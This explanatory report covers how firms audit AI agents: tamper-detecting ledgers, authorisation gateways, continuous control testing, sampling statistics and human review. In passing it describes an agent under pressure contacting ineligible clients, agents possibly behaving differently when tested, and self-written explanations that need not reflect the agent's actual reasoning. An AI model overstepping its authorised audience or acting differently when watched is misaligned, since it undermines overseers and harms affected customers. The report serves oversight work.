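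Records also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, 19 of its 28 records of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lacked tool calls that the model had made. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nothing in the records showed which ones. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

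Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one change to a copy of each of 115 records, then asked people and language models which records looked altered. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. One model caught 85% of the altered copies but also wrongly flagged 42% of the originals.

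A second record worked much better. The researchers kept a ledger outside the harness of the messages between it and the model, then compared the two records. Using rules fixed before the runs, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations (97%) and flagged none of 84 clean records. These were short coding tasks in a test environment, and a bank would find it harder to set up such a ledger across all its systems, but the difference between 37% and 97% is still large.

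*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains why the second record is necessary. If the policy agent's log lists two approved changes, those may be the only changes it made, or it may have made a third without approval and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so no test of the log alone can distinguish them, and signing the log doesn't help.

It is easier for an auditor to disprove a claim than to support it. A single policy change with no matching approval refutes "staff approve every large increase", provided the list of approvals is complete. To support the claim, she needs independent evidence that would have revealed any exception.

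The insurer's policy system keeps its own history of changes, which staff can compare with the agent's log. A change with no log entry suggests that the log is incomplete, while a log entry with no matching change suggests that the action failed or was invented. The comparison can't find actions missing from both records, such as a promise the agent texted to a customer from an unmonitored account.

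### Linking an action to its authority

A complete record may still not settle whether anyone authorised an action. Extending the *Auditable Agents* framework, Zhao constructs an example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. That claim is too vague to check, so the auditor first sets out the policy version, the period, the records needed, who writes each one and the rule for reaching a verdict. The EU AI Act's logging duty does not settle these points, because it requires records without specifying which ones would prove a given claim.

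The firm's policy requires a person to approve the exact recipient and attachment in a separate authorisation system before the agent sends an email. For one email, the approval in that system, the agent's log and the mail server's delivery record match. For another, the agent's log shows only that a user clicked "confirm" in the agent's own chat window. The authorisation system's list is complete and contains no approval for that email, so sending it broke the policy and the firm's claim is false. For a third email, the authorisation system's log was lost in a storage migration. Zhao treats that case as undecidable, and the missing log as a separate record-keeping failure.

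The approval for Mrs Okafor's policy should likewise include Daniel's name and the £910 premium. If Shah's entry reads only "change approved", it could refer to a premium of either £910 or £1,910.

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) builds this link into the system that carries out the action. For the policy change, its design would work roughly as follows.

1. The insurer issues a digital contract that states who the agent acts for, what it may do, which rules apply and until when.
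2. The model proposes adding Daniel at £910.
3. A gateway compares the proposal with the contract and signs a decision to allow or refuse it.
4. A separate component, the only one with credentials to change policies, sends the planned change to a recorder.
5. The recorder seals the entry, and only then does the change go ahead.

Afterwards, a program checks that a valid contract covered the whole run, that the gateway allowed every change, that no change followed a refusal, that the hash chain is intact, and that the recorded inputs match their fingerprints. If all five checks pass, the system issues a certificate.

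If only the recorder has credentials that can alter a policy, every alteration has to go through it, which solves much of the missing-event problem. But this depends on how the insurer manages its passwords, and cryptography can't guarantee it. If an old administrator account still works, someone can use it to change a policy without the recorder capturing the change, and the certificate for the agent's run will still be valid.

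The recorded inputs also let an investigator replay the steps, using Daniel's licence record as it stood at 10.03 rather than the live database, and check whether the result is the same. The mathematical guarantee holds only if identical inputs always lead to the same next step. A language model on a supplier's computers may not meet that condition, and the supplier may have retired the version used. In that case the insurer could replay the other steps using the model's recorded output, but could not show that the model would produce that output again.

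Rhodes and Kang, who work for AlphaBitCore, built a single-machine prototype that added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run. They tried 10,000 times each to bypass the gateway and to alter the log, and the checks rejected every attempt. They acknowledge that this confirms that the mechanism works but does not test its security, because the checks look for the same breaks that these attacks cause. An attacker with a stolen signing key would be a harder test.

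A valid certificate also doesn't mean the action was good, since the contract may allow the agent to add drivers without checking their licences.

### Evidence that software can read

A supervisor may ask whether a system meets a particular requirement, which records of its actions don't directly show. Firms usually answer with documents that staff write by hand. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a format for writing controls and test results as structured data, so that software can read and compare them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, developed it for cybersecurity, and the US government's programme for authorising cloud services requires it.

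*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) extends OSCAL with 16 properties for AI. A compliance officer writes each control as a measure, a threshold and a reason for the threshold, then states whether a failure should create a log entry, trigger a warning or stop the process. The control also links to the risk it addresses, the planned treatment, the objective and the firm's policy. An auditor who finds a failed fairness check can follow those links to learn why that number mattered to the bank.

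Developers add a few lines to the code that trains or runs a model. Each time the pipeline runs, the software carries out the checks and produces a file of results, a list of corrective actions for any failures, fingerprints of the data and model, an inventory of software components and a description of the computing environment. A bank that retrains a model every fortnight would get new test results each time, tied to the version it had just built.

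The researchers mapped each property to articles of the AI Act, to ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) and to NIST's framework for AI risk. For example, checks on training data correspond to Article 10 of the Act, and checks on accuracy to Article 15. One record can refer to all three texts, so the bank does not need to write three documents about the same test. The mapping is the researchers' own reading, and they accept that regulators would have to recognise the format before firms could submit evidence in it.

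The pipeline was tested on two systems. The first was a simple credit-scoring model trained on 1,000 records from a public German dataset, which passed four of five checks. The fifth check compared outcomes between age groups and gave a ratio of 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50, so a blocking control would have stopped the training. The second system was a ready-made model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans, for which the pipeline produced 37 results across groups of patients.

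One of the four passes is doubtful. The paper's summary of results gives the ratio between men and women as 0.818, just above the minimum of 0.80. But the rates it reports for the two groups, 27.68% and 35.16%, give a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The results file passed NIST's format check, but that check covers the file's structure, not which ratio is correct, so an auditor would still have to recalculate it.

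Neither system was an agent or used a language model, and the pipeline collects evidence before release. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues describe a live-monitoring component only as a possibility. The lead author founded the company that maintains the toolkit. OSCAL looks promising as a common format for the tests a deployment gate requires, but no evidence yet shows how well it would describe an agent's daily actions.

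### When the record changes nothing

In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) studied what basic controls do for a small firm by simulating a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and a compliance consultant who came in two days a month. Its agent had to email quarterly updates to existing clients who counted as professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. The database held 415 invented contacts, and in the main version 14 met all three conditions.

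A simulated manager then sent six messages complaining that the agent had reached too few people, but none told it to break a rule. In half of the uncontrolled runs, the agent's instructions listed the three conditions. In the other half, they only described its job as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting. Further runs added four controls: a stated purpose, a restricted search tool, a check before each action and a ledger comparing the authorised audience with the one the agent used.

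| Set-up, with all six messages | Runs in which the agent searched too widely | Runs in which it contacted ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions stated | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Conditions not stated | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Conditions not stated at first, then all four controls added | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The paper's abstract gives two breaches in 15 when the conditions were stated, but that figure matches a milder test with three messages. The fair comparison is four against 13. In the worst run the agent emailed 220 people, of whom 206 were ineligible. The firm could not demonstrate consent for 131 of them, or about 60%. (The abstract's figure of 94% without consent appears to count everyone who was ineligible for any reason.)

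Voroshilov reports that the ledger had no effect on any outcome measure, as one would expect from a control that only keeps records. The experiment can't confirm this, though, because the ledger was active in every run that had any of the added controls, so its effect can't be isolated.

A compliance officer reading the emails one at a time would have found nothing wrong, because each looked normal and contained correct figures. The breach was in who received them. The emails also did not record the searches behind them. With the ledger, the firm could show a regulator which audience it had authorised, which one the agent had used, and when the agent had come under pressure and refused.

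A firm therefore shouldn't expect a log to make an agent behave better, or remove the log because error rates stay the same without it. The zeros for the other three controls are limited evidence. They come from one invented firm and mainly one model, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the author has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. Voroshilov describes the study as proof that the failure can happen, not an estimate of how often it does.

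In 30 of the runs the agent also explained its refusals, 108 times in total, and sometimes cited privacy law that nobody had shown it. Voroshilov treats these passages as evidence of what the agent did, not why it did it, citing 2023 research that found models' explanations do not always reflect how they reached an answer. The same model writes the explanation, and no outside source confirms it. If the policy agent writes that it checked Daniel's licence, the query in the licence database's log is better evidence that it did.

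Experts disagree on whether to keep such explanations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the reasoning out, because its form varies between models, it may contain private information and suppliers' contracts may forbid storing it. Logged reasoning can help an investigator decide where to look, but readers may give it too much weight. In tests by Dai and colleagues, three language models that read agents' records overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words.

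### Storage, personal data and scattered records

The records themselves take up little space. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, a typical run of eight events compressed to about 1.1 kilobytes, so 10,000 runs a day for 30 days would need roughly 330 megabytes. Replay also requires the documents and tool responses that the agent read. These could add ten to a hundred times as much data, but even 33 gigabytes a month is cheap to store.

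The contents of those files are a bigger problem. The full record of one policy change includes Mrs Okafor's message, her son's age and his licence history. After a year, the agent's log duplicates much of the customer database, and the auditors, engineers and investigators who use it may have no right to see all of that data. Auditors and financial regulators want records that nobody can delete, but data protection law pushes firms to delete personal data they no longer need.

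One solution is to keep the hashes permanently and the contents only for a limited time. The firm encrypts the contents, stores them apart from the hash chain and makes them unreadable when the retention period ends. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, clears the encrypted contents but keeps each entry's hash and decision, so the chain can still be verified.

Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own encryption key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three and read no others. But anyone who obtains the master key for a batch, perhaps through a court order, can read every event in it. Because the master key can regenerate the individual keys, the firm has to destroy it as well to erase the contents. Whether this counts as erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is unsettled, partly because the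 details left behind, such as times and tool names, may still identify a person.

Erasing the contents also weakens the evidence. The insurer can still prove that its agent applied pricing rule 12 on a certain date, but it can no longer replay the decision or check whether the agent read the right licence record. The retention period therefore has to cover the time in which customers might dispute a decision, and an insurer that wants to delete data early should finish its testing first.

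In most firms, no single system holds the whole record. Mrs Okafor's message is in the customer-service system, the approval in the authorisation system, the tool call in the agent's log and the result in the policy system. A supplier may hold the record of which model answered. Somebody has to match these entries, which is easy if they all carry the same reference number and sometimes impossible if they don't. If the policy system keeps its history for seven years but the agent's log lasts six months, the insurer can compare the two records for only six months.

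When several agents work together across organisations, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns the job of keeping the audit trail coherent to whoever runs the software that coordinates them. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale (2026) proposes linking the technical records to approvals, waivers and formal statements of compliance, so that a reader could trace a policy change to the person who authorised it.

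The insurer can find the gaps with little effort before a regulator does. Each month, someone could pick 20 policy changes from the policy system rather than the agent's own log, try to assemble all seven entries for each, and note how long it took and which entries were missing.

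## Testing controls continuously

A person can assemble by hand the records behind 20 policy changes a month, but not those behind 2,000 payments a day. In continuous auditing, software compares new records with written rules at least daily and sends the exceptions to a person. Researchers at an American telephone company built a working version more than 30 years ago.

### From telephone bills to present practice

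A survey of internal audit at AT&T identified the company's large computer systems as a potentially very large risk. In response, AT&T's Bell Laboratories developed the Continuous Process Audit System (CPAS). *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989) contrasted CPAS with traditional auditing. Later researchers usually start from Vasarhelyi and Halper's *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991, republished 2018).

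*CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) describes a system in which copies of management reports travelled over a network to the auditors' own computer, where software extracted the figures and compared them with set standards. Because the software read only reports the billing system already produced, it put little extra load on that system.

Some tests compared several figures. The amount billed should equal the value of invoices received, minus those rejected for errors, adjusted for any change in the amount held back. Suppose $10 million of invoices arrive, the system rejects $200,000, and it holds back $300,000 more than the day before. The bills should then total $9.5 million. If they total $9.1 million, an alarm goes off, and the auditors start looking for the missing $400,000 that day instead of at the next annual audit.

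Vasarhelyi recommends several levels of alarm. Minor alarms concern the auditing software itself, and others go to operating managers. More serious alarms go to the auditors, and the most serious warn top management of a crisis.

The method cost more to start than a traditional audit. Knowledge of how the systems worked was spread among many more people than the team had expected, and someone had to keep the rules up to date. Vasarhelyi thought most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set good alarm thresholds. An insurer whose agent changes every fortnight would have to repeat some of this work after each material change.

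Continuous auditing did spread. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (2018) cites a 2006 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers in which half of the responding firms used some form of it. That could mean one monthly report, so the figure is weak evidence of how much those firms tested. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, now has a guide to the method, *GTAG 3 Continuous Auditing*, which advises audit departments to set a strategy, arrange a regular supply of data, build indicators, and report and manage the results.

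### One automated test

Suppose the insurer requires a person's approval before its agent pays a garage more than £5,000 for a repair. A compliance officer has to turn this requirement into a rule that software can run. She decides the limit applies to the whole repair, so the rule adds up all payments with the same repair number. If the total exceeds £5,000, the rule requires an approval dated before the payment that took the total over the limit.

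Each night, software collects the payments from the payment system, the repair numbers from the claims database and the approvals from the authorisation system. It takes nothing from the agent's own log and reconciles the payments with the bank statement.

On Tuesday the software runs the rule on 2,000 payments. It passes 1,996, fails one, and reports the other three as untested because they have no repair number. If it counted those three as passes, missing repair numbers could improve the insurer's results.

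The payment that failed the test was one of two the agent made for the same repair, £3,100 and then £2,600, for a total of £5,700 without approval. The software opens a case with an owner and a deadline. An investigator finds that the garage billed parts and labour separately, and that the payment system applied its £5,000 cap to each invoice. The fault is in the cap, and rewording the agent's instructions might hide it. The investigator then runs the rule on the past year's payments to find earlier cases.

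Engineers change the cap so that it counts all payments for a repair. In a test copy of the system, staff submit another pair of invoices totalling £5,700, which the system should now block, and an ordinary invoice, which it should pay. The investigator closes the case only when both tests pass and the nightly rule has run cleanly on the live system.

The retest has to include the check that failed. In the credit-scoring trial by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, the age check failed. The team then adjusted the data to reduce differences between men and women, and ran two checks on the trained model, one for accuracy and one for gender. Both passed, but neither covered age, and the team acknowledges that the age problem remained. A dashboard showing only the latest round would have displayed two passes and no failures.

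### Settings, actions and outcomes

The insurer can check its agent's settings, its actions or their outcomes. A check on settings might confirm that the agent has no permission to approve repairs. The split-payment rule checks every action. An outcome check tests whether the insurer paid the right amount for a repair the garage actually did.

Software can easily check settings and actions because they are usually recorded. To check an outcome, someone has to find out what should have happened, perhaps by reassessing the claim from the original documents or inspecting the car. This can take weeks, and two competent assessors may disagree on a fair price. A firm that automates whatever is easiest to check will therefore collect plenty of evidence about permissions but little about outcomes for customers.

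Checking every payment removes the uncertainty of sampling, but it still misses errors that the rule doesn't cover. AT&T's billing equation would still have balanced if the company had charged every call at last year's rates. The insurer's rule would pass a £4,900 invoice for a repair that never took place, because it covers only the total and the approval. The IIA suggests also looking for outliers. An analyst might notice that one garage's invoices cluster just below £5,000, but she would still need to find out whether the repairs were genuine.

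### FedRAMP 20x

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which certifies cloud services for US government agencies, provides some of the best public evidence on automated testing across many organisations. Under its older path, FedRAMP certifies a service on a point-in-time assessment based mainly on paperwork. FedRAMP 20x, launched in March 2025, relies much more on automated checks. Providers supply measurements of their own security, organised under Key Security Indicators.

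FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) says providers should, wherever reasonable, change their systems by redeploying a version-controlled copy instead of editing the live system. A provider could test this by comparing the live system with the stored version. This would have revealed the server that Knight Capital missed.

During the pilot, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers to check machine-based resources at least every seven days and other resources every three months.

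| Stage | Period | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 pilot | April to September 2025 | 26 complete submissions, 13 of them reviewed during the phase |
| Phase 2 pilot, at the "moderate" level | November 2025 to March 2026 | 14 qualifying submissions |
| Full certification | Final rules from June 2026 | First Class A certification in August, first Class C announced in November |

Classes A to D set increasingly demanding requirements. The first full Class C certificate went to Perplexity, an AI search company. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, describes Class C as the closest to the old "moderate" level. According to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* (2026), 26 companies received limited pilot certificates while FedRAMP was developing the final rules, and nearly 100 have entered the wider certification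 pipeline. Class D is further behind, and FedRAMP (2026) published proposed requirements for a Class D pilot on 15 October.

FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* concludes that the approach can show a service's security in near real time and replace static yearly assessments. FedRAMP was assessing its own pilot, and the recap does not report how many weaknesses the automated checks found or missed. Its account of the difficulties is more convincing. Submissions ranged from extremely good to "terribly confusing". Although providers had automated their checks, people still had to review the results, and unexpected demand left half of the submissions unreviewed at the end of the phase.

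In its recap of the second phase, FedRAMP (2026) reports that assessors were unsure how deep and how broad their testing should be. Reviews went faster when providers clearly defined what counted as a failure, and when the assessor had reviewed the code that ran the checks. Reviewing that code is essential because a broken check could return "pass" every week even when the control had failed.

Independent assessments are much less frequent than the checks. EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 providers must include every indicator in a yearly independent assessment. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) makes the assessment optional for Class A. If a provider accidentally breaks a weekly check just after its yearly assessment, the check could produce about 50 meaningless passes before the next one.

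The indicators measure security, so Perplexity's certificate is evidence of how the company protects its service. It doesn't show that the answers federal staff receive are accurate.

### AI Trust OS and the limits of scheduled checks

Ordinary compliance software connects to the systems a customer has declared, such as its cloud account and staff directory, and reads their settings on a schedule. In *AI Trust OS*, Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) argue that this method works poorly for AI because developers put AI systems into use without telling compliance staff, and because many of the risks lie in behaviour that can't be seen in any setting.

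The design keeps the scheduled checks and adds a search of the logs of AI monitoring tools for systems missing from the register. When a check fails, the software creates a task with an owner, a severity and a suggested repair. Closing the task triggers another scan of the affected service.

The team tested the design on 6 April 2026 in a single workspace belonging to a company it calls Acme Financial Services. The software connected to eight services and scored the company's compliance at 61 out of 100. It also found a custom AI model in production with no owner, risk rating or record of how it was trained. A check limited to the register would have missed this model.

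Bandara and colleagues overstate their approach when they claim that it eliminates unknown AI systems, because the search covers only the services that the customer has connected. If a team runs an agent in another cloud account and sends its logs nowhere, the software cannot find the agent. The register becomes more complete, but its coverage still depends on someone declaring the right accounts.

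The evidence can also become outdated before it expires. Each result is valid for 90 days, and an agent that changes every fortnight will go through about six new versions in that time. The design allows events to trigger checks as well, so a firm could start one after every material change. It would then need to cancel the old result at the same time.

Bandara and colleagues say that, to protect privacy, the checks read settings and other descriptive data, never the content of prompts. One setting records whether a logging tool removes personal details. But the software also found 43 email addresses and 112 full names, among other details, in 2,847 log entries, which it could not have done without reading the text. A check that read only the setting would not have shown whether the removal worked.

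The results table also miscounts the critical findings, which matters to anyone who relies on automatic summaries. Its rows add up to five, but the table's total and the paper's account of the results both give four. The missing finding concerns GitHub, where the company manages changes to its code. The projected score of 84 after repairs depends on fixing "the four critical findings", so a board could approve the plan without hearing of the fifth.

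### What a clean sample proves

Since people have to investigate most outcomes, a firm will usually check a sample. If staff examine *n* randomly chosen actions and find no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is:

*p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>*

If a random sample of 60 actions contains no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 4.9%. At that failure rate, only one in 20 such samples would contain no failures. For larger samples with no failures, dividing three by the number of cases gives almost the same limit as the exact calculation.

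| Clean random cases | 95% upper limit | Failures this allows in a million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 49,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A sample of 60 often contains no mistakes even when the agent makes them every day. At the insurer's usual error rate of one in 200, 74% of random samples of 60 would contain none.

Supporting an error rate limit of 0.01% takes about 30,000 cases without an error. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours of work, or nearly three people for a year. A single error raises the number needed to about 47,000. The agent also makes only 20,000 payments in ten working days, so if it changes every fortnight, no version makes enough payments. The insurer could combine cases from different versions only if it had good reason to think the changes between them did not affect the error rate.

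These figures also hold only if each case provides separate information. Copies of one agent share a model, instructions and tools, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If 50 copies read the same invoice correctly, the insurer has learned little about how they would read other invoices.

Survey statisticians have a standard adjustment for samples taken in groups:

*Effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

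Here *m* is the number of cases in each group, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the cases within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose staff check 3,000 payments, 300 on each of ten days, and ρ is 0.05. The effective sample is about 188, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to roughly 1.6%. If all the payments on each day succeeded or failed together, the ten clean days would count as ten cases, and the limit would be 26%.

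A clean sample contains no failures, so the insurer would have to estimate ρ from past errors or make a cautious guess. It should also spread its sample over many runs (separate sessions of the agent), dates and garages. A sample taken only in the second week of June can't reveal a fault that appears only at the end of the month, however large the sample is.

An agent may also behave differently under test than in use, so the insurer should sample live payments as well as test cases.

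### AI models as testers

An AI model could recalculate a payment in seconds, which makes 30,000 outcome checks practical. It would read the original invoice and claim, decide what the insurer should have paid, and compare its answer with the agent's, although the model makes mistakes too.

The rates that Dai and colleagues measured for one model show why false alarms matter. The model caught 85% of altered records but wrongly flagged 42% of unaltered ones. On a day with 2,000 payments and ten errors, a tester with those rates would catch eight or nine errors and flag about 836 correct payments, so only about one flag in 100 would be right. Checking payments is a different task from spotting altered records, and a newer model might do much better.

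If the insurer knows the tester's error rates, it can correct for them:

*True failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of failures caught − false alarm rate)*

Suppose the tester flags 3% of payments, catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of correct payments. Correcting for these errors gives a failure rate of about 1.3%. If the tester instead wrongly flags 2.5% of correct payments, the estimate falls to about 0.6%. When failures are rare, a small error in estimating the tester's accuracy can matter more than the sample size.

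A clean result is also weaker evidence if the tester misses some failures. If the tester misses one failure in five, the insurer needs about 37,500 clean cases, instead of 30,000, to support a failure rate limit of 0.01%.

This correction works only if the tester's miss rate holds for the agent's own mistakes. Suppose the agent gets 1% of payments wrong and the tester misses a fifth of those errors, leaving the insurer with undetected errors in 0.2% of payments. If both run on the same model, however, the tester may misread the same smudged invoices as the agent and miss four-fifths of the errors. Undetected errors would then affect 0.8% of payments, even though the tester's general error rate looked acceptable. Deloitte's plan for second-line risk agents has the same weakness.

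Planting faults is a useful way to measure a tester, but it can hide this problem because people plant only the faults they can imagine. The insurer should also try the tester on real mistakes that customers, garages or staff found. If the tester catches 90% of the planted faults but only 30% of the real ones, the insurer should use the lower figure.

Using a different supplier's model for the tester would probably reduce the errors it shares with the agent, though models trained on similar material may still share some. The tester also needs the original invoice. If it receives only the amount the agent extracted, it can't detect a misreading, whichever model it uses.

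A change to the tester can make its measured error rates outdated. If the supplier updates the tester's model on Thursday and flagged payments fall by half on Friday, the payment agent may have improved, or the tester may have started missing more payments it should flag. The insurer can find out by running the old and new versions of the tester on the same payments, provided it can still use the old one.

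## Human review when volumes grow

People who check an agent's work also make mistakes, and how many of the agent's errors they miss can change with their workload even if the agent stays the same. *Agents of Change* (2026), a report by the British technology trade body techUK, lists human oversight at scale among the problems that financial firms are working on. "Human oversight" can mean very different arrangements, and each needs its own evidence.

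### Four kinds of human involvement

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members are securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI on 25 May 2026. The toolkit is non-binding and covers all types of AI system, including agents, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). It sets out four classes of human involvement, according to Mondaq. The examples and evidence in this table follow from IOSCO's definitions but are not IOSCO's own.

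| Class | Who decides | Example at the insurer | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in control | The system can't act, and a person may use or ignore its advice | A tool suggests a repair price to a claims handler | The tool has no way to act, and handlers decide well even when its advice is wrong |
| Human in the loop | The system acts only if a person approves | Shah approves a premium increase above £200 | She approved that exact change beforehand, and approvers catch bad proposals |
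| Human on the loop | The system acts unless a person objects | A clerk watches payments that will leave in ten minutes | The clerk was watching, had the time and information to object, and could block a payment |
| Human out of the loop | The system acts without a person | The agent pays invoices under £5,000 | Automated checks and loss limits work, and samples of finished payments are correct |

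One agent can fall into several classes. The insurer's payment agent handles small invoices with humans out of the loop and large ones with a human in the loop, so the register should give a class for each type of action.

Human-on-the-loop oversight leaves the least evidence, because doing nothing counts as consent. The log looks the same whether the clerk examines a payment and lets it go or never looks at it. The insurer could ask her to confirm every half hour that she is watching, but that would prove only that she clicked a button. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Riley (1997) for the finding that this kind of vigilance decays.

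According to Mondaq, IOSCO also warns that overseers may rely too much on AI and may be unable to oversee some processes adequately. IOSCO wants firms to consider whether overseers understand the system's limits and whether anyone is accountable for the oversight.

### How many reviewers a firm needs

The referral rate is the share of cases an automated process passes to a person for decision. It largely determines the number of reviewers:

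*Reviewers needed = cases × referral rate × minutes per case ÷ working minutes per reviewer*

Suppose a bank's agent handles 10,000 cases a day and refers 20% of them, and each referral takes 15 minutes to review. That makes 2,000 referrals and 500 hours of review a day. If each reviewer can spend six hours a day on cases, the bank needs 84 reviewers. The table shows what happens if volume grows tenfold.

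| Cases a day | Referral rate | Minutes per case | Hours of review a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 15 | 500 | 84 |
| 100,000 | 20% | 15 | 5,000 | 834 |
| 100,000 | 2% | 15 | 500 | 84 |
| 100,000 | 20% | 1.5 | 500 | 84 |

If the time per case stays the same, the existing staff can cope only if referrals fall to 2%. The agent would then decide 18,000 cases a day that it would previously have referred. That is fine if the agent has improved. But if the bank has merely loosened the referral threshold, and the agent gets 5% of those cases wrong, it will make 900 bad decisions a day that no reviewer sees.

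A bank can end up in the last row by accident, though none would choose it openly. If volume grows, the bank doesn't hire more reviewers, and every case still has a deadline, reviewers have to work faster. The approval record for a 90-second review looks much the same as the record for a 15-minute one.

A small shortfall in review capacity takes a while to show. If volume rises by 10%, the bank gets 2,200 referrals a day, but its staff can review only about 2,000. After ten working days the backlog is one day's work, but after 50 a new referral waits a week.

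### Identity checks for a credit product

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identity of applicants for an American consumer credit product. The previous process, which combined fixed rules and manual work, handled about 100 cases a day and took a median of two to three days. With the agents, about four in five cases finished the same day without a reviewer. People reviewed the rest, which finished within a week.

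This is an improvement for most applicants, though some of the referred fifth may have waited longer than before. The four-in-five figure also excludes the roughly one in nine applicants who could not pass the two-factor login because they had only one working contact channel, such as a phone number but no email address. Counting them, about 71% of applicants got a same-day result.

Guda and colleagues also claim that the review queue grew in proportion to the referral rate "rather than with total volume". That can't be right if the referral rate stayed at one in five, because reviewers would then receive 20 cases a day when the total is 100 and 2,000 when it is 10,000. Automation cut the share of cases sent for review, but the number of reviews still grows in proportion to the number of cases.

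Their own model of waiting times depends on the same assumption. In simplified form:

*Average time = automated time + referral rate × review time*

If the automated part takes almost no time and review takes a full week, the average is 0.2 × 7, or 1.4 days. The model keeps the review time fixed at any volume. But with ten times the cases and the same staff, the backlog and the review time would grow every day. Guda and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out queueing and any effect of workload on the referral rate.

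The case is also too small to show how review scales. It includes a daily volume only for the old process. At 15 minutes each, 20 referrals a day would take five hours, less than one reviewer's working day. Outsiders can't check the figures because the institution's records are confidential.

The paper is more useful on why cases were referred to human reviewers. To protect personal data, the agents saw only selected fields from each document, and any case that needed other information went to a reviewer. The institution could have reduced referrals by giving the model more fields, but this would have exposed it to more personal data and more text that might contain malicious instructions.

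In the paper's reference design, a case also goes to a person whenever a control fails or part of the evidence is missing. This is a sensible default for one case, but if the logging service broke at the bank with 10,000 cases a day, every case could need review. That would take 2,500 hours a day, and the bank has staff for 500. A firm that relies on human review as its fallback therefore needs a plan for when all its cases need review at once, even if the plan is only to stop taking cases.

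Human approval caused a failure of its own. The compliance team removed an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agents could not use the new policy until a person signed it off. Meanwhile they kept putting customers through the old check. Internal audit found the problem, and the system's monitoring did not. (Another passage describes the sign-off as the remedy for this failure, so the order of events is unclear.)

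Guda and colleagues suggest sending affected cases to human review while a new policy awaits approval. If a quarter of the automated cases were affected, the referral rate would rise from 20% to 40%.

### What an approval proves

Shah's approval of the £910 premium would have left the same record whether she recalculated the price or only clicked "approve". Much the same is true of the approvals without comment in He and colleagues' study of code review.

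Auditors knew about this problem long before AI agents. In *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States, warned that checking for a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself" that a review was effective. The alert concerns managers' reviews of financial figures, and the standard it interprets is now *AS 2201*.

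According to the alert, auditors should find out what the reviewer actually did, including the information she used, the differences that made her investigate, the steps she took and the conclusions she reached. They should also consider whether she had the competence and authority for the job. In one example, managers compare their branch's monthly expenses with the budget and the previous year. The auditor repeats some of these comparisons and checks whether the managers spotted the same differences.

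An auditor could test Shah's work in the same way by recalculating the premium for 30 changes she approved. Correct premiums alone would not show that her review works, because the agent may have proposed the correct premium each time. The PCAOB likewise tells auditors to test a control directly and not infer that it works from an absence of errors. The sample therefore needs to include proposals that were wrong when they reached her.

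The same reasoning appears in *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development and clinical trials. It treats human review as a control that needs its own evaluation, because workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken the review.

### How well people check an AI's suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people catch an AI's mistakes by asking 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each paired with a figure labelled as coming from an AI. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven, four of which contained errors.

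Participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly. They would have scored 57% by rejecting every figure without looking. Their accuracy depended heavily on the type of error.

| Error in the AI's figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Correct number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke the rules explained in the tutorial | 31% |

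Participants also rejected good figures. To see that one figure was technically correct, they had to understand the difference between two ways of counting emissions, and only 21% accepted it.
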